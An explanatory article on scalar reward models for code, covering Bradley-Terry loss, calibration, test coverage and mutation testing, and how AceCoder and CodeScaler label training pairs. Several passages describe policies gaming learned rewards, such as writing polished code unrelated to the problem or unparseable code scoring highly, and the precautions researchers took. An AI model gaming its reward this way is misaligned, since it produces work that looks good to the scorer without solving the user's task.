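# Scalar reward models for code generation and the several dimensions of code quality

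## What does a reward model for code do, and what makes a program good?

A reward model for code is a trained model that takes a programming problem and a candidate program and returns a single number, which should be higher for better programs. Developers use this number to choose among programs that a language model has written, and to train the language model to write programs that score higher. In both uses, the reward model replaces a slower check, usually running the program against tests and sometimes having an experienced programmer read it.

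Language models have become good at short, self-contained problems. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems, success rates have risen from single digits to over 95%, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). Whole applications are harder. In *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write complete, installable projects, and no model scored above 45% on the functional tests. Even a program that works may be slow, use too much memory, be hard to change or be vulnerable to attack.

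### One problem, three programs

In a small exercise typical of job interviews, a program receives a list of whole numbers and a target. It must return two entries from different positions in the list that add up to the target, in either order, or nothing if no such pair exists. Here are three ways to write the program.

- The slow program tries every pair. It is always right, but on a list of 10,000 numbers with no matching pair it performs 49,995,000 additions. It stores almost nothing beyond the list itself.
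- The fast program goes through the list once and keeps a set of the numbers it has already passed. For each new number it looks up whether the missing partner is in the set. It is always right too, and the same list costs it 10,000 look-ups, but the set may grow to 10,000 numbers.
- The buggy program is about as fast. It reduces the list to its distinct values and looks for the partner among those. To avoid using one entry twice, it rejects any partner equal to the number itself, and so it fails when the answer is a pair of duplicates.

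In Python the buggy program looks like this:

```
def find_pair(numbers, target):
    values = set(numbers)
    for x in values:
        if target - x in values and target - x != x:
            return x, target - x
    return None
```

A unit test is an input together with the expected result, and a program passes the test if its output matches. Four tests are enough here:

| List | Target | Expected result | Buggy program returns |
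|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 7, 11, 15 | 9 | 2 and 7 | 2 and 7 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 100 | nothing | nothing |
| 3, 3 | 6 | 3 and 3 | nothing |
| 3, 5 | 6 | nothing | nothing |

The pass rate is the share of a problem's tests that a program passes. The slow and fast programs both pass 100%, and the buggy one passes 75%.

### Choosing programs and training the model that writes them

The language model that writes the programs is called the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N programs for the same problem, the reward model scores each, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the scores are 1.2 for the slow program, 2.0 for the fast one and 2.3 for the buggy one. Best-of-3 then selects the buggy program, even though the other two are correct. The method depends on the reward model ranking programs correctly, even when they differ by only a few symbols, as the fast and buggy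 programs do.

Reinforcement learning uses the number earlier, during training. The policy writes programs, each program receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes the policy more likely to write programs like the highly rewarded ones. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained policies with two kinds of reward. One was the score of a learned reward model. The other was 1 if the program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. On the four tests above, this second reward is 1 for both the slow and fast programs and 0 for the buggy one, so training with it does not favor the fast program over the slow one.

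The learned reward model in that work is a language model that outputs one number instead of predicting the next piece of text. A small output layer computes this number from the model's internal state at the end of the program. The developers train the model with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of programs, with one program in each pair labeled "better".

### Five qualities and how to measure them

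*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) trained reward models on five criteria for code, and the descriptions in the table follow the instructions given to those models. The measurements are common ones from other work.

| Criterion | What it covers | A common measurement | Must the code run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Right algorithm, adherence to the specification, handling of edge cases | Pass rate on tests | Yes |
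| Execution efficiency | Fast algorithms and data structures, no unnecessary computation, caching | Running time, or the number of processor instructions | Yes |
| Memory efficiency | Economical data structures, no memory leaks, orderly release of resources | Memory in use during the run | Yes |
| Readability and maintainability | Clear names, consistent formatting, separate modules, comments where needed | Static analysis: style checks, indices of complexity | No |
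| Security | Checks on input, safe encoding of output, proper error handling | Static analysis: number of dangerous patterns | No |

Static analysis means examining the text and structure of a program without running it.

Running time is the obvious measure of speed, but Paul and colleagues warn that it varies from run to run unless the program runs in a tightly controlled environment. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) therefore counts processor instructions, and gives credit for a low count only to programs that pass every test. Without that condition, the buggy program would earn nearly as much credit for speed as the fast one. Pan and colleagues measure memory use by averaging samples of the physical memory a program occupies while it runs, which can hide a short peak.

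Readability can't be measured as directly. Pan and colleagues use the Maintainability Index, a formula computed from the code's structure, and concede that it doesn't account for good naming or clear architecture. *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses Pylint, a static checker for Python that reports undefined names, unreachable code, unused variables and style violations. Such a checker takes little compute and catches real defects. But the buggy program has no undefined names or unreachable lines, so this kind of check gives no reason to score it below the fast one.

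Security tools search for known dangerous constructions. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses Bandit, an analyser for Python, to penalise patterns such as the function `eval`, which executes any text it receives as code. The exercise with the two numbers poses little security risk unless someone adds a line that reads the list as typed text and passes it to `eval`. A stranger could then run commands on the machine, but all four tests would still give the same results. One of the benchmarks in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) therefore counts a program as a success only if it passes the functional tests and also satisfies security constraints. Paul and colleagues point out that static analysers match patterns on the surface of the code and miss weaknesses that depend on other packages or on what happens at run time.

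### Three meanings of "test coverage"

Test coverage is not among the five criteria. It describes a set of tests, and only indirectly the program under test. Writers also use the phrase for three different things:

- The share of the code that the tests execute. Statement coverage counts lines; branch coverage counts the outcomes of decisions, so that each "if" must come out both true and false at least once.
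- The share of the tests that a program passes. This is the pass rate, and "coverage" is a misleading name for it.
- The power of the tests to expose faults. A suite has more of this power if fewer wrong programs get through it.

Even in a six-line program, tests can execute all the code and pass without revealing a bug. This happens if the buggy program is run on only the first two tests from the table, with targets 9 and 100. The test with target 9 executes the line that returns a pair. In the test with target 100, the condition is false for every number, so the loop runs to its end and the final line executes. Together the two tests execute every line and take every branch, and the program passes both. Statement coverage, branch coverage and pass rate are all 100%, but the tests miss the duplicate bug because neither input contains two equal numbers that add up to the target.

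Mutation testing is an attempt to directly measure how well tests expose faults. A tool makes small changes to the program, each of which produces a "mutant". The tests catch a mutant if its output differs from the original's on at least one of them. The mutation score is the share of mutants caught, excluding those that behave identically to the original on every input. Suppose the tool deletes the last part of the condition in the buggy program, which rejects equal partners. The two tests give the same results as before, so this mutant survives, and a careful programmer would infer that no test covers equal partners. The programmer might respond by adding a test with the list 3, 5 and the target 6. This test catches the mutant, which wrongly returns 3 and 3, but the original buggy program passes it, so the mutation score improves while the bug remains undiscovered.

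Research on real test suites supports the same conclusion about coverage but is less settled on mutation testing. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites Inozemtseva and Holmes's finding that coverage does not correlate strongly with a suite's effectiveness after controlling for the number of tests, and treats mutation analysis as the stronger criterion. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) takes the same view and uses mutation results to guide a language model that writes tests.

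Results may differ for programs written by language models. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) had five language models write 233,300 programs for problems from four benchmarks and found 73,785 of them faulty by comparison with a reference solution. They discarded faults that almost any test would reveal and kept the hardest fault for each model and task, 6,066 in all. For each fault, they drew tests at random from a pool of model-written tests until the suite matched the coverage of the whole pool. On average, suites built for statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults, those built for branch coverage 38.9%, and those built for mutation score 32.2%. The paper's abstract reports a marginal advantage for mutation testing, but these averages do not support that. Because the study excluded easy faults, these rates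 apply to bugs that survive casual testing and not to bugs in general.

A test triggers a fault when the faulty program gives a different output from a correct one. To detect the fault, the test must also have the right expected result. In the same experiment, detection was only about 1 to 2%. For example, the test with the list 3, 3 triggers the duplicate bug, but if its author ran the buggy program and wrote down "nothing" as the expected result, the program passes. Language models that see the faulty code tend to write expected results that match its wrong output. When Hamidi and colleagues withheld the code and supplied only the task description, detection improved by about 6.6 percentage points on average, but most faults still went undetected.

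*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that when models wrote their tests from bug-free code, coverage correlated moderately with the detection of real bugs in comparisons across models. When the code already contained the bug, the correlation was weak throughout. This matters for reward models because a policy's candidate programs often contain bugs, and the tests run on them frequently determine which program in a training pair is labeled "better".

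A reward model that takes only a problem and a program can try to predict the pass rate, but it can't judge test coverage or how well tests expose faults unless the policy's answer includes tests. Paul and colleagues include "test coverage" among their search terms for finding code changes that improve readability and maintainability. It is reasonable to group a programmer's habit of writing tests with those qualities, but doing so doesn't measure pass rate, coverage, or the ability to expose faults.

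### Four ways to score a program

Pointwise scoring gives each program a score without showing the scorer any other program. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two programs together and decides which is better. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its judgement or score as text, whereas a scalar reward model returns a number from a trained output layer. Execution-based scoring runs the program, on tests or under a profiler (a tool that records time and memory), and computes the reward from the results.

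The categories overlap. A generative reward model can grade one program or compare two. A scalar reward model learns from pairs but then scores each program separately, so a model trained on pairs can still be pointwise rather than pairwise. Using a learned score also has different practical requirements from running the code. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) performs best-of-N selection with one reward model pass per candidate and no code execution, whereas selection by tests needs trustworthy tests and a sandbox, an isolated environment where unknown code can do no harm.

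### Several qualities, one number

The slow program uses the least memory, and the fast program takes the least time. Almost anyone would choose the fast one for long lists on a server, but the slow one may be better for short lists on a small device. A scalar reward model that receives only the problem and the program must rank the two programs the same way in both cases.

Somebody therefore has to decide how much weight each quality gets. *SecureCodeRL* sets explicit weights, adding 0.6 times a functional score to 0.4 times a security score. If the functional score is the pass rate, the buggy program, which passes three of the four tests and contains nothing that Bandit would flag, scores 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.85. A program that passes all four tests but has a security finding that halves its security score gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 and ranks lower. That order is debatable, and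 nobody could tell from the totals alone that the first program is incorrect and the second is unsafe.

Pan and colleagues also use a weighted sum, for five qualities other than correctness, with weights ranging from 0.12 for efficiency to 0.36 for maintainability. They publish the five scores beside the total, so a reader who disagrees with the weights can choose different ones. A learned reward model doesn't provide separate scores. It learns how to trade one quality against another from the pairs in its training data, and most of those pairs record only which program did better on tests. What is lost when correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security become one number, and how much does that matter to someone who uses the number to choose programs or train a policy?

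## How does Bradley-Terry training turn pairs of programs into one score?

A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from labeled pairs of programs but scores each program separately. In training, a formula converts the difference between two programs' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other. Because the formula uses only this difference, a single score is little evidence of whether a program is correct.

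### From text to a number

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The developers put the problem first and the program after it. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and revises it layer by layer. In most language models, a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole problem and the whole program. Zeng and colleagues pass this last hidden state through a linear layer that outputs a single number.

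A linear layer multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose hidden states had only three numbers and the weights were 1, 0.5 and 1. If the fast program from the earlier exercise ends in the hidden state (0.5, −1, 2), its score is 0.5 − 0.5 + 2 = 2.0. If the buggy program ends in (0.5, −1, 0.5), its score is 0.5. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the score is still a weighted sum, with the same weights for every problem. Two programs may have quite different hidden states and still get the same score.

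Zeng and colleagues train all of the language model's weights, so training changes the hidden states as well as the final sum. Zhu and colleagues start from an existing general-purpose reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, rather than an ordinary language model, and train it further on pairs of programs to produce CodeScaler.

### From two scores to a loss

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths. A linear layer can also return negative numbers, so the strength of program a is e raised to the power of its score, r(a):

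```
P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))
             = 1 / (1 + e^-(r(a) - r(b)))
             = sigmoid(r(a) - r(b))
```

The second line comes from dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(a). The sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^-z), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1, and turns zero into 0.5.

Training looks for scores that make the labels in the data as probable as possible. If the pairs are independent, the probability of all the labels together is the product of the probabilities for the individual pairs. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the search for a maximum into the search for a minimum. The result is the negative log-likelihood, which for one pair is:

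```
loss = -ln P(better beats worse)
     = -ln sigmoid(r(better) - r(worse))
```

If the fast program scores 2.0 and the buggy one scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. In the earlier best-of-3 example, the buggy program scored 2.3 and the fast one scored 2.0, so the gap was −0.3, the probability was 0.43 and the loss was 0.85.

| Gap, better minus worse | Probability of the label | Loss | Strength of the correction |
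|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| −0.3 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which equals 1 minus the probability. It determines how much a training step raises the better program's score and lowers the worse one's. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order get the largest corrections, and pairs that it already separates widely in the right order get almost none.

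The loss never reaches zero, so a model that already ranks every training pair correctly can still lower it by widening the score gap in every pair. The size of the gaps therefore depends partly on how long the model is trained, and a gap of 3 in one reward model may not mean the same as a gap of 3 in another.

### What the loss leaves open

Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives 12.0 and 10.5. The gap is still 1.5, so the probability and the loss stay the same. Each pair contains two programs for the same problem, so the shift could differ between problems. Adding 10 to every score on one problem and subtracting 4 from every score on another would leave the total loss unchanged. Best-of-N selection wouldn't change either, since it only compares programs for the same problem.

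A score of zero therefore has no particular meaning, and the loss does not make scores on different problems comparable. A program that scores 2.0 on one problem may be less likely to work than one that scores 0.5 on another. In practice, scores may still be somewhat comparable across problems because the same network computes them all.

A score also isn't the probability that a program is correct, even after applying the sigmoid. Sigmoid(2.0) is 0.88, the estimated chance that the fast program is preferred to another program for the same problem with a score of zero. After the shift by 10, the same calculation gives more than 0.9999, though the program hasn't changed. If a policy writes eight wrong programs, one still has the highest score, and there is no fixed threshold below which a user could safely discard it.

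The basic model assigns no probability to a tie, because the probability that a beats b and the probability that b beats a add up to 1. Zeng and colleagues multiply the loss by zero whenever two programs have the same pass rate. Zhu and colleagues only pair programs that pass every test with programs that fail at least one. Under either rule, the slow and fast programs never form a training pair, because both are correct. The trained model will still nearly always give them different scores, as a by-product of what it learned from other pairs. A developer could train on a tie by setting the target probability to one half, which would pull the two scores together. But this would teach the model that the slow and fast programs are equally good, even though one is faster.

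### How far apart are correct and incorrect programs?

Zhu and colleagues checked CodeScaler's scores against test results for programs from a reinforcement learning run. Correct programs scored 10.94 on average and incorrect ones 3.77. In randomly drawn pairs of one correct and one incorrect program, the correct one had the higher score 87.9% of the time.

Ranking accuracy depends on how often the incorrect program in a pair scores higher than the correct one, and therefore on the spread of the scores as well as their averages. Putting the difference between the two averages, 7.17, into the Bradley-Terry formula ignores that spread, because it treats every pair as if both programs had average scores. Sigmoid(7.17) is 0.9992, which suggests about one mistake in 1,300 pairs, but the actual rate was about one in eight. If a correct program gets 5 and an incorrect one gets 8, that is a mistake,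 and a gap of 20 in some other pair doesn't make up for it.

The spread of the scores can be calculated from the reported effect size, Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. CodeScaler's value is 1.71, so the standard deviation is about 7.17 / 1.71 = 4.2. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of that width, the gap between the scores of a random correct program and a random incorrect one has an average of 7.17 and a standard deviation of 4.2 × √2, or about 5.9. The gap would then be positive in 88.7% of pairs, close to the reported 87.9%, so the bell curves seem to be a fair approximation.

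An effect size of 1.71 is large by the usual conventions, but the two curves still share about 39% of their area. A user who judged single programs by a cut-off of 7.36, halfway between the averages, would reject about 20% of the correct programs and accept about 20% of the incorrect ones.

Zhu and colleagues call the scores "well-calibrated", but the measures they report concern ranking and separation, not calibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so among all the pairs to which it gives 80%, the favored program should be the better one in 80% of cases. A rough estimate from the bell curves suggests that CodeScaler is overconfident. Averaged over pairs, the sigmoid gives the higher-scoring program a probability of about 95%, but that program is the correct one in only about 88% of pairs. Dividing all the scores by a suitable constant would lower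 these probabilities without changing any ranking.

Zhu and colleagues do not say whether the two programs in a pair came from the same problem, which weakens both the estimate and the figure of 87.9%. If they often came from different problems, some of the mistakes reflect differences between problems that Bradley-Terry training never corrects, and the model may be better calibrated within a problem than the estimate suggests. But accuracy on new problems could be lower, because the programs came from the same base policy and problem collection as CodeScaler's training pairs, with no mention of held-out problems. Within groups of programs for the same problem, Zhu and colleagues report that the program with the highest score was correct 79.8% of the time. The significance of that result depends on how many correct programs the groups contained.

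### Training on pass or fail

Developers can also train a scalar reward model without pairs. They label each program 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, and penalize the squared distance between the label and the sigmoid of the score:

```
loss = (sigmoid(r) - label)^2
```

If 70% of the programs the model can't distinguish from one another pass, the average loss is lowest when the sigmoid returns 0.7. The sigmoid's output therefore estimates the probability of passing, and a score of zero means even odds. The fast program, with a score of 2.0, has a loss of 0.01. The buggy program, with a score of 0.5, is correctly ranked below it but has a loss of 0.39, because sigmoid(0.5) is a 62% probability of passing and the program fails. Shifting the scores now changes the loss, and adding 10 to both would raise the buggy program's loss to almost 1.

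This loss can also use problems on which every sampled program passed or every one failed, which yield no pairs. The slow and fast programs both have the label 1, so training pushes both scores up. However, this loss corrects confident mistakes only weakly. For a correct program with a score of −5, the slope of the squared error is about 0.01, while the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss is about 0.99 for a pair whose scores are in the wrong order by 5 points.

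Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MARTI-MARS²*, compared the two losses directly. Their system has several language models search together for a program, and it needs a reward model to choose among candidates that pass the public tests but may fail the hidden ones. They started from the same Skywork checkpoint as CodeScaler and trained one version with each loss, on programs for problems from the DeepCoder collection, which Zhu and colleagues also used. They tested both versions on programs for 175 separate problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. These programs came from the policies both before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the percentage of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct program scores higher, so guessing would give 50.

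| Reward model | AUC, programs from before policy training | AUC, programs from after policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork checkpoint, no further training | 71.2 | 73.0 |
| Trained with Bradley-Terry loss | 67.4 | 66.7 |
| Trained with squared error | 78.7 | 79.3 |

Squared error scores more than 11 points higher on both sets, but the measure probably favors it. Wang and colleagues appear to pool the programs from all problems before computing the AUC. Suppose a model gives the correct program 3 and the incorrect one 1 on an easy problem, and 0 and −2 on a hard one. It ranks the programs correctly within each problem, so best-of-N selection would make no mistakes. But when the programs are pooled, the incorrect program with 1 ranks above the correct program with 0, and the AUC drops to 75. Squared error trains a model to avoid such errors across problems, but the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't.

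Pooling may not fully explain the result, because the Skywork checkpoint was tested the same way and further Bradley-Terry training made it worse. Zhu and colleagues got a much stronger result from that checkpoint with the same loss, though on different programs, so Wang and colleagues may have had a poor training run or less suitable pairs. The results from Wang and colleagues are a good reason to prefer squared error when a user wants to compare scores across problems or set a threshold. They provide little evidence about which loss is better for choosing among programs for a single problem, which is what Wang and colleagues' own system does.

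### Ratings and distributions

The same choice came up earlier with reward models for general assistants. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia had people rate pairs of responses on a five-point scale and say which response was better and by how much. They could then train one model to predict the ratings and another to predict the preferences, using the same prompts and responses. They too left out ties, which were the 22% of samples whose average preference rounded to zero.

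The test was RewardBench, in which a model must score the better of two responses to the same prompt above the worse one. Regression on the helpfulness rating alone reached 93.0 overall, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss reached 91.5. Bradley-Terry did better in the mathematics and code category, with 97.9 against 95.8 for regression. RewardBench never compares responses to different prompts, so the arbitrary zero point of Bradley-Terry scores doesn't affect the results. The difference between the losses is far smaller than in *MARTI-MARS²*.

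The Nvidia team also tried two losses that use the strength of a preference, m, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The margin loss subtracts m from the gap before applying the sigmoid, so the model has to score responses further apart when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by m, so pairs with stronger preferences count for more. For a gap of 1.5 and m = 3, the ordinary loss is 0.20, the margin loss 1.70 and the scaled loss 0.60. The overall result stayed at 91.5 with the margin loss but rose to 92.7 with the scaled loss. Training on ratings first and then on pairs with the scaled loss gave 93.7, better than either approach alone. For code, m could stand for a difference in pass rate or running time.

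A more recent alternative replaces the single score with a distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a language model's next-token probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as the probabilities of those ratings. Training on a pair maximizes the chance that a rating drawn for the better response is strictly higher than one drawn for the worse response. Suppose program a has a 50% chance of a 7 and a 50% chance of a 5, and program b always gets a 5. Then a wins half the time and ties half the time. The average ratings, 6 and 5, serve as the scores. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of the continuous version of this approach, where the responses' distributions differ only in position. Letting the shape and width vary as well can also show how uncertain a rating is, or that a response has two plausible ratings far apart.

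Replacing the new loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1% to 2.1%. A further step uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie parts of the scale to absolute quality. With this step, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on RewardBench was 5.18%, compared with 26.72% for the same language model without reward training. The baseline was not a Bradley-Terry model, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement in calibration comes from the choice of loss. Most of the training data was general text. On the code problems in PPE Correctness, a benchmark of tasks with checkable answers, the models with the new loss scored between 54.1 and 67.4, and the largest model scored lowest.

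### From score to training reward

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses their size. Zhu and colleagues train policies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of programs for one problem. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get the program's advantage. Training then makes the policy more likely to write programs with a positive advantage and less likely to write those with a negative one.

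Subtracting the group's average suits Bradley-Terry scores because it removes any shift that applies to the whole problem. But dividing by the standard deviation can make a small score difference count as much as a large one. In a group of two, a correct program scoring 11 and an incorrect one scoring 4 get advantages of +1 and −1. The fast and slow programs, scoring 11.0 and 10.8, get the same advantages, although the loss never trained the difference between two correct programs. With a pass-or-fail reward, the policy would learn nothing from this second group. Zhu and colleagues credit the learned score's finer gradations for their gains over pass-or-fail rewards. They may be right, but some of those gradations are not based on any label.

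When the reward comes from running tests, a program with a syntax error fails automatically. A reward model doesn't run the code, so it may give a high score to code that looks plausible but can't run. Zhu and colleagues therefore accept a response only if it contains a single block of code and a parser can read that code. This check catches a missing bracket but not a bug in code with valid syntax.

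Invalid responses still need a lower reward than any valid program, and Bradley-Terry scores have no lower limit. If the valid programs in a group scored −3 and −5, a reward of zero would rank an invalid response above both. Zhu and colleagues therefore give invalid responses zero and valid programs the softplus of their score, ln(1 + e^r), where r is the score. Softplus is always positive. It is close to zero for very negative scores and almost equal to the score for large positive ones.

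However, the arbitrary shift matters again when a response in the group has a fixed score of zero. The table shows a group with the fast program, the buggy program and a response that doesn't parse, before and after adding 10 to the raw scores.

| Response | Reward | Advantage | Reward after adding 10 | Advantage after adding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast program | 2.13 | +1.26 | 12.00 | +0.84 |
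| Buggy program | 0.97 | −0.07 | 10.50 | +0.56 |
| Unreadable code | 0 | −1.19 | 0 | −1.40 |

The Bradley-Terry loss is identical in both cases, but after the shift GRPO reinforces the buggy program. This wouldn't happen with CodeScaler's average scores, because in a group with rewards of 10.94, 3.79 and 0, the incorrect program gets a negative advantage. The effect should also fade during training, since Zhu and colleagues saw responses with fragmented code mainly early on. Still, a developer who applies the same mapping to another reward model would benefit from first checking where its scores lie.

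Zhu and colleagues took two further precautions against code that parses but earns its score in unintended ways. Because a policy might learn to write polished programs that have nothing to do with the problem, they added training pairs in which the worse program is a solution to a different problem. They also kept a penalty for moving too far from the original policy, which some recent methods drop, and found that it made training with a reward model more stable.

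The CodeScaler paper also tests the syntax check and the softplus mapping apart from CodeScaler's own training, by adding both to the unmodified Skywork reward model and training a policy with it. The policy's success rate rose from 18.5% to 20.74% on LiveCodeBench and from 23.22% to 27.45% on CodeContests, another set of contest problems. Because the two steps were added together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

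## What do the tests behind the training labels decide?

The Bradley-Terry loss raises the score of the program labeled "better". For most code reward models, developers choose that label by running both programs on a set of tests and applying a fixed rule to the pass rates, without reading the programs. The rule and the tests therefore determine what the reward model learns to score highly, and AceCoder and CodeScaler differ in both.

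### Where AceCoder's tests come from

Zeng and colleagues started with 124,006 Python exercises from three public collections. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote each exercise as a clearly structured problem and generated about 20 tests for it. The model inferred the expected results from the problem, without running a program, and often got them wrong.

To remove bad tests, the team had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, write one program for each problem. They deleted every test that program failed, then dropped any problem with fewer than five tests left. These steps removed roughly 39% of the original tests and left 87,149 problems with an average of 15.87 tests each, or about 1.38 million tests in total.

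The filter checks whether the tests agree with one program, which may be wrong. Suppose the stronger model writes the buggy program for the exercise with the two numbers. That program fails the test with the list 3, 3, so the filter deletes the only test that exposes the bug, and the program's pass rate becomes 100%. If GPT-4o-mini had written "nothing" as the expected result for that list, the test would survive, and the correct programs would fail it. Zeng and colleagues argue that the surviving tests are consistent with one another and point to the same implicit program. This consistency is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the program is correct.

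### Two rules for making a pair

For each problem, Zeng and colleagues sampled 16 programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the same model they then turned into a reward model. They formed a pair only if it met three conditions:

```
winner's pass rate > 0.8
winner's pass rate > loser's pass rate + 0.4
loser's pass rate  > 0
```

The first two conditions exist because a small difference in pass rate may not mean that one program is more correct. The third excludes programs that pass no tests, since many of these fail only because of a small syntax error or a missing package. The rule produced about 300,000 pairs from 46,618 problems. The other problems yielded no pairs and were not used in training.

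Zhu and colleagues used a stricter definition of "better" for CodeScaler, in which the winning program in each pair must pass every test and the losing one must fail at least one. They took the programs from a 250-step reinforcement learning run, with eight programs per problem, and discarded those from the first 100 steps. This gave 52,574 pairs.

The table applies both rules to four programs for a problem with eight tests. Program A passes all eight (1.0), B passes seven (0.875), C passes four (0.5) and D passes none (0).

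| Possible pair | Lead | AceCoder's rule | CodeScaler's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.125 | No, the lead is too small | Yes |
| A over C | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| A over D | 1.0 | No, D passes nothing | Yes |
| B over C | 0.375 | No, the lead is too small | No, B fails a test |
| B over D | 0.875 | No, D passes nothing | No, B fails a test |
| C over D | 0.5 | No, C passes too few and D nothing | No, C fails tests |

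AceCoder's rule yields one pair and CodeScaler's yields three. The pair of A and B matters most for choosing programs, because A is right and B is nearly right. AceCoder's rule can never produce such a pair, because it requires a lead of more than 0.4 and a pass rate can't exceed 1.0, so the loser must pass less than 60% of the tests. The buggy program from the earlier exercise passes 75%, which is too high for a loser and too low for a winner, so it can't appear in any pair. If it failed only one test in 16, its pass rate would be 94%, and it could appear in training only as a winner.

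AceCoder's wide margin protects against bad tests. With 16 tests, one wrong expected result changes a program's score by one test, or about six percentage points, while a winner must lead by at least seven tests. CodeScaler's rule has no such protection, because one wrong expected result makes every correct program fail. If another program makes the matching mistake, it becomes the winner and the correct programs become losers.

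CodeScaler's rule therefore needs more reliable tests. Zhu and colleagues took theirs from DeepCoder, which kept a problem only if it had at least five tests and an official solution passed all of them. An official solution is better evidence than a model-written program that the existing tests are right, but it can't show that they catch every bug.

CodeScaler also trains on extra pairs in which the worse program solves a different problem, so "better" can also mean that a program addresses the right problem. Zhu and colleagues trained versions with 0%, 30% and 50% of this extra data and tested them on a held-out set that included mismatched programs. The AUC was 0.911 without the extra data and 0.990 with either 30% or 50%. The average score of mismatched programs fell from −6.87 without the extra data to −14.85 with 30% and −17.45 with 50%. These results show that the model learned to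 reject irrelevant code, which is much easier than finding a bug in a program that addresses the right problem.

### Speed counts only if a program times out

Neither rule can prefer the faster of two programs that pass every test, such as the slow and fast programs from the exercise.

Speed can still affect a label if the tests have a time limit. The slow program would need a few seconds in Python on a list of 10,000 numbers with no matching pair. With a one-second limit it would fail, and CodeScaler's rule would pair it as the loser against the fast program. The label would record the failure but not that speed caused it. A program that finished just inside the limit would count as fully correct.

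Zhu and colleagues give an example of tests that are too small to reveal a slow program. In a problem from rStarCoder, a large collection with machine-made tests, the program must count the ways to plant a flowerbed with 2n − 2 spaces so that exactly n flowers of the same type stand in a row. n can be anything from 3 to 30, but the tests stop at 9. A program that explores the arrangements recursively, without storing intermediate results, passes them all. It branches two ways at each space after the first, so it follows about 33,000 paths when n is 9 and more than 10^17 when n is 30. It would not finish the larger case in any practical time, yet either pair rule would accept it as a winner.

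The missing tests probably result from how rStarCoder checks its expected outputs. A model writes 16 programs for each problem, and the pipeline runs them on at least 50 inputs. If most of the programs give identical outputs on the whole set, the pipeline accepts those outputs as correct. Large or unusual inputs, which are the most likely to separate good programs from bad ones, tend to drop out because they make programs time out or disagree.

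### What happened when the tests or the rule changed

Zeng and colleagues trained AceCoder's reward model with and without the test filter, then used each version for best-of-16 selection. For programs written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, filtering raised the average success rate from 45.2% to 47.7%, with gains on every benchmark. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the average rose only from 56.6% to 57.6%, and some results got worse. On HumanEval-Plus, which adds harder tests to HumanEval, success fell from 86.0% to 82.9%, a difference of five problems out of 164. Filtering seems to help overall, but the evidence is weaker for Qwen, the stronger model.

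Zhu and colleagues compared a reward model trained with verified tests to one trained with synthetic tests. The first learned from programs for DeepCoder problems, and the second from programs for KodCode, a collection in which GPT-4o wrote both the solutions and the tests. They then used each one as the reward to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, on rStarCoder problems. The table also includes a policy trained on rStarCoder's tests without a reward model. CodeForces is a set of problems from the contest site of that name.

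| Source of the reward | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on KodCode | 23.79 | 28.19 | 11.58 |
| Reward model trained on DeepCoder | 24.50 | 30.75 | 15.95 |
| rStarCoder's own tests | 23.30 | 29.44 | 13.19 |

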